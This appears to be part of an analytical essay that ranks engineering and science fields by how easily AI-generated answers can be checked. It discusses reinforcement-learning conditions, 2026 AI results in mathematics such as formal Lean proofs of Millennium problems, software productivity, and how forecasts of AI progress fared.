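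The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Wei lists five conditions for this to work well: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku meets most of these conditions, but a new diet does not, because it would take years to find out whether it helps.

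Fast checking matters because a model learns so little from each attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, one version of the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) for each problem from a mathematics competition. A right-or-wrong mark at the end carries at most one bit of information. If training takes 100,000 attempts and each takes one second to check, the checks take 28 hours on one machine. If each check takes two hours, as a stent simulation does, they take almost 23 years, though 1,000 machines could finish in just over a week. If each check is a rocket firing and there is one every four weeks, they would take about 7,700 years.

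Wei's conditions cover most of the five properties of a field, but they omit the harm from a failed test, because a wrong answer inside a data centre doesn't injure anyone. His rule is therefore more useful for predicting what AI systems will learn than what they will be allowed to try.

His evidence is also partly circular. He points out that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check, but he also says that benchmarks that aren't easy to check would struggle to become popular. As a result, there are few scores for the tasks that would test the rule.

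Some answers are easy to check but extremely hard to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from a 617-digit product in a reasonable time. Much of the internet's encryption relies on this difficulty. A nearly right guess looks no better than a badly wrong one, so partial credit doesn't help. Wei limits his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve", but this makes the prediction hard to refute, since someone can always say that an unsolved task was impossible.

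A check can also be easy but incomplete. Alperen Keles, who writes about verification, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same software. Each would test what they cared about, so a program could pass one set and fail the other.

Wei acknowledges that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key. In engineering, that work includes building a simulator, measuring a new alloy or agreeing on a safety code. A field's prospects can therefore improve without any change in the AI.

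### Nine fields compared

The table lists the fields from most to least promising. Nobody has measured most of these properties, so the entries are rough judgements about typical problems.

| Field | Cost of a cheap test | Its predictive validity | Time per real test | Harm from a failed test | Completeness of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very low | Practically exact for formal proofs | Seconds to a day | None | Nearly complete |
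| Software | Very low | High for stated behaviour, low for usefulness | Days to months of use | Usually small | Partial |
| Antennas and optics | Low | High | Days to weeks | Small | Nearly complete |
| Chip design | Low for one block, high for a whole chip | High for logic | Several months | Large financial loss | High for logic |
| Structural parts | Low | High for stiffness, lower for cracking | Hours for a load, months for wear | Small on a test rig, severe in use | High where codes exist |
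| Enzymes | Low | Moderate | Days to weeks | Small | High for a single reaction |
| Engines | Moderate to high | Moderate | Months | Severe | High, but long |
| Materials | Low | High for simple properties, low for usefulness | Days to make, years to prove durable | Usually small | Partial |
| Drugs for chronic disease | Low | Low | Years | Severe | Partial |

Mathematics is likely to yield first because nobody has to build anything and proof checkers make practically no mistakes. Software follows because a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, even though the tests cover only part of what users want. Antennas and optics rank third because the equations are reliable and a workshop can quickly make a prototype to measure. Chip design comes next. Its logic simulators are equally good, but a mistake that reaches the factory can take months and millions of dollars to fix.

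Structural parts rank fifth because an agent can calculate how far a part will bend much more accurately than when it will crack, and the improved stent and wind foundation haven't been built. Enzymes rank just below them because simulators predict their performance less accurately, although a laboratory can test thousands of variants in days. Engines rank lower because simulations miss some of what happens in a flame and a failed firing can wreck the hardware. Materials come next to last because researchers can predict that a crystal is stable without knowing how to make it or what to use it for. Drugs for chronic disease come last because results in cells and animals are poor predictors of success in patients, and AI has not clearly raised the success rate in patients.

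Problems within a field also vary widely in difficulty. A shelf bracket is much easier to design than a bracket in a jet engine, and an antibiotic is easier to develop than a drug for chronic pain. Agents will probably solve the easy problems in a low-ranking field before the hard ones in a high-ranking field.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write an argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step and reject any that does not follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of Lean's small checking program in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Engineers seldom have a second simulator that is this independent of the first.

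AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise from two or three solved problems to about 42, but the errors show that even a mathematical evaluator can be unreliable when people write the answer key.

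On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth releasing for about 9% of the problems, and some of those results are partial.

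Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have a Lean proof. Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders would need those to judge how reliable the model is.

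A mathematical argument without a formal proof still needs an expert to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In areas of mathematics that nobody has formalised, a shortage of experts can therefore slow the checking of results, much as a shortage of test stands slows physical testing.

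Answers that are easy to check can still take a lot of computing to find. The October results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time each, on average. But in September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for about 88 hours on one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* (2026). A single agent would have needed about 100 years. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

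On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

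Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement correctly states the intended problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis to the one already in Mathlib.

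A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

People can use such results before they understand them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium problem, had removed technical complications from his work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). He wasn't sure that anybody understood the proof, which nobody had yet verified. An engineer could also use an unexplained design, but would have more trouble adapting it or finding out why it failed if it did.

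### Software

Software ought to benefit almost as much as mathematics, because computers can run the tests and nobody has to build a factory. Yet MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% and releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

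Amdahl's law can reproduce this gap. If coding takes up about 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code, fitting it into existing products and fixing what users complain about. This is only one possible explanation, since the 180% is the top of a range, more activity does not always mean faster work, and each release may now contain more.

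The flat downloads may be more important. A test can confirm that a program does what its author intended, but it can't create demand for the program. Similarly, an invention agent could give a company hundreds of working brackets, pumps and radios when it has customers for only three of them. Physical products also have to get through factories, suppliers and regulators, so they could easily lose more of the gain than software does.

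### Whether agents make conceptual leaps

The table's order assumes that if designs can be checked, a good enough search will find a good one. Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, argued in a 2026 talk that this is often untrue. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports her view that the best research agents improve quickly on an open problem and then level off, while human experts keep improving. The agents are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar ones.

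In her account, search works well when someone can measure progress, but nobody knows how to measure novelty or the promise of an idea that does not work yet. Her example is the vacuum tube, which inventors developed to amplify radio signals and which later made electronic computers possible. A program rewarded for building better calculating machines in the 1800s would have kept improving the abacus.

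As a remedy, Raileanu proposes keeping a varied population of ideas and having an LLM judge which ones a person would find interesting. Her team has also built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million different AI research tasks, so that agents can practise making discoveries. Early results suggest that training on more varied tasks improves performance on unfamiliar ones. However, all of these tasks run on a computer, so success on them would be weak evidence that an agent could make discoveries that need a laboratory.

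*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay by Alvin Djajadikerta for Asimov Press, argues that current AI predicts well within existing concepts but doesn't replace them. In 1849 the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they fell with height above the Thames. He blamed foul air in low places, but the cause was contaminated water. A model trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have found a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one. The essay also describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that learned to predict planets' orbits without forming any representation of gravity.

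The cholera example is a better argument against predicting from fixed data than against agents that can ask for new measurements. In the 1850s John Snow compared households supplied by different water companies and linked cholera to the water, decades before doctors accepted that a microbe caused it. An agent with access to the same city could have proposed that comparison. Albert, the group of agents that explored invented worlds, found some laws that were in no book, although each world had only about five laws.

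The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with AI progress levelling off well below human experts, at least in mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving one would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be his field's "Move 37", a move DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that looked like a mistake to experts but helped to win the game.

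However, Alpöge supplied some of the central ideas. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He replaced one technique, which doesn't work for whole numbers, with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he has not yet mastered the parts it worked out. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Until people understand the 17 million lines, nobody can say whether they contain a new concept or a very long combination of old ones.

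OpenAI's October release may be evidence on whether a model can find good problems for itself. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at the company, had come up with them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked.

Many inventions don't need a new concept. An agent can design a lighter bracket or a smaller antenna using familiar shapes and equations. A treatment for a chronic disease may need one, because the right target may lie outside current theory. In the early 1980s, drug companies were competing to make better acid blockers for stomach ulcers when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused many ulcers. An agent told to design the best acid blocker might have succeeded without treating the infection.

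### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. According to Understanding AI, the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems in number theory might still struggle with a practical task like planning a wedding.

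The famous results will do little for engineers. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have shown that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start out calm and reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. The result does not reduce the computing needed to simulate ordinary flows. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but physicists already used the theory because its predictions match experiments.

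Other mathematical work could help chemistry and chip design directly. A method that calculated the behaviour of electrons more efficiently would make chemical simulations more accurate with the same amount of computation. Formal proof can check chip designs that have too many possible inputs to simulate. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4×10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a proof can cover them all. In the 1990s, a faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million. Microsoft originally developed Lean to check software, so skill in writing Lean proofs is already close to practical use in checking both chips and software.

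Results outside mathematics are mixed. GPT-6 Astra, which did well on FrontierMath, also redesigned a stent and accurately measured a plate's properties using a faulty simulator. But several other recent models did badly on the plate task at their usual settings. Astra's success in both mathematics and engineering doesn't prove that practice in one improved the other, because it may have had more training in both. To test whether mathematics helps, a laboratory could train two copies of a model, give only one of them extra mathematics training, and compare their designs.

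A related question is whether general-purpose systems will replace specialised ones. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the company's own test. Three former medallists graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* contrasts this general model, which used ordinary language and no tools, with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a neural network with formal mathematical software. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the result impressive but asked how well it would transfer to other sciences.

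Since then, the most convincing results have combined general models with specialised programs. A general model helped find the Riemann proof, and a specialised checker convinced other people it was correct. The stent results also favoured combining an LLM with a conventional optimiser. General systems seem better at deciding what to try and which tool to use, while specialised programs remain better for a fixed calculation repeated millions of times. An invention agent needs both, so its maker may gain more from connecting good tools than from replacing them.

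### Forecasts and how they fared

Most forecasts about AI in science that outsiders can already score are about mathematics. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

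| Forecast | Chance or date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold before the end of 2025 (prediction markets) | Under 20% | OpenAI reported a gold-level score in July 2025, under slightly looser rules |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (expert panel, 2025) | 60% | The Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the Riemann proof in November 2026 |
| Another Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 10% | The Riemann proof met this too |
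| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Tao) | About 2050 | It came in 2026 |

This event came much earlier than the experts seem to have expected, though a 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. If they had spread the 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given the first year a 4% chance. If the two events were independent, the Olympiad and superforecaster estimates together implied a chance below 2% that both would happen. People quote these forecasts partly because they failed so visibly, so the table probably exaggerates how badly forecasters do in general.

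Older forecasts on the website Metaculus are harder to score. In late 2024, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. Whether AI has done so depends on how much credit Alpöge deserves and whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result counts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter criteria. The AI system must work alone, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2033, from only 14 forecasters.

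Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions. This prediction is still unresolved. Results in mathematics have supported it so far, though OpenAI's model apparently left thousands of problems unsolved in its October evaluation.

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve in fields such as mathematics, where it gets an answer within seconds. That does not justify shortening every other forecast. Plans for physical technology have often been too optimistic, including the Nanofactory Collaboration's hope of selling nanofactories by 2030. The phase III trial of rentosertib will follow each patient for 52 weeks, however good AI becomes at mathematics.
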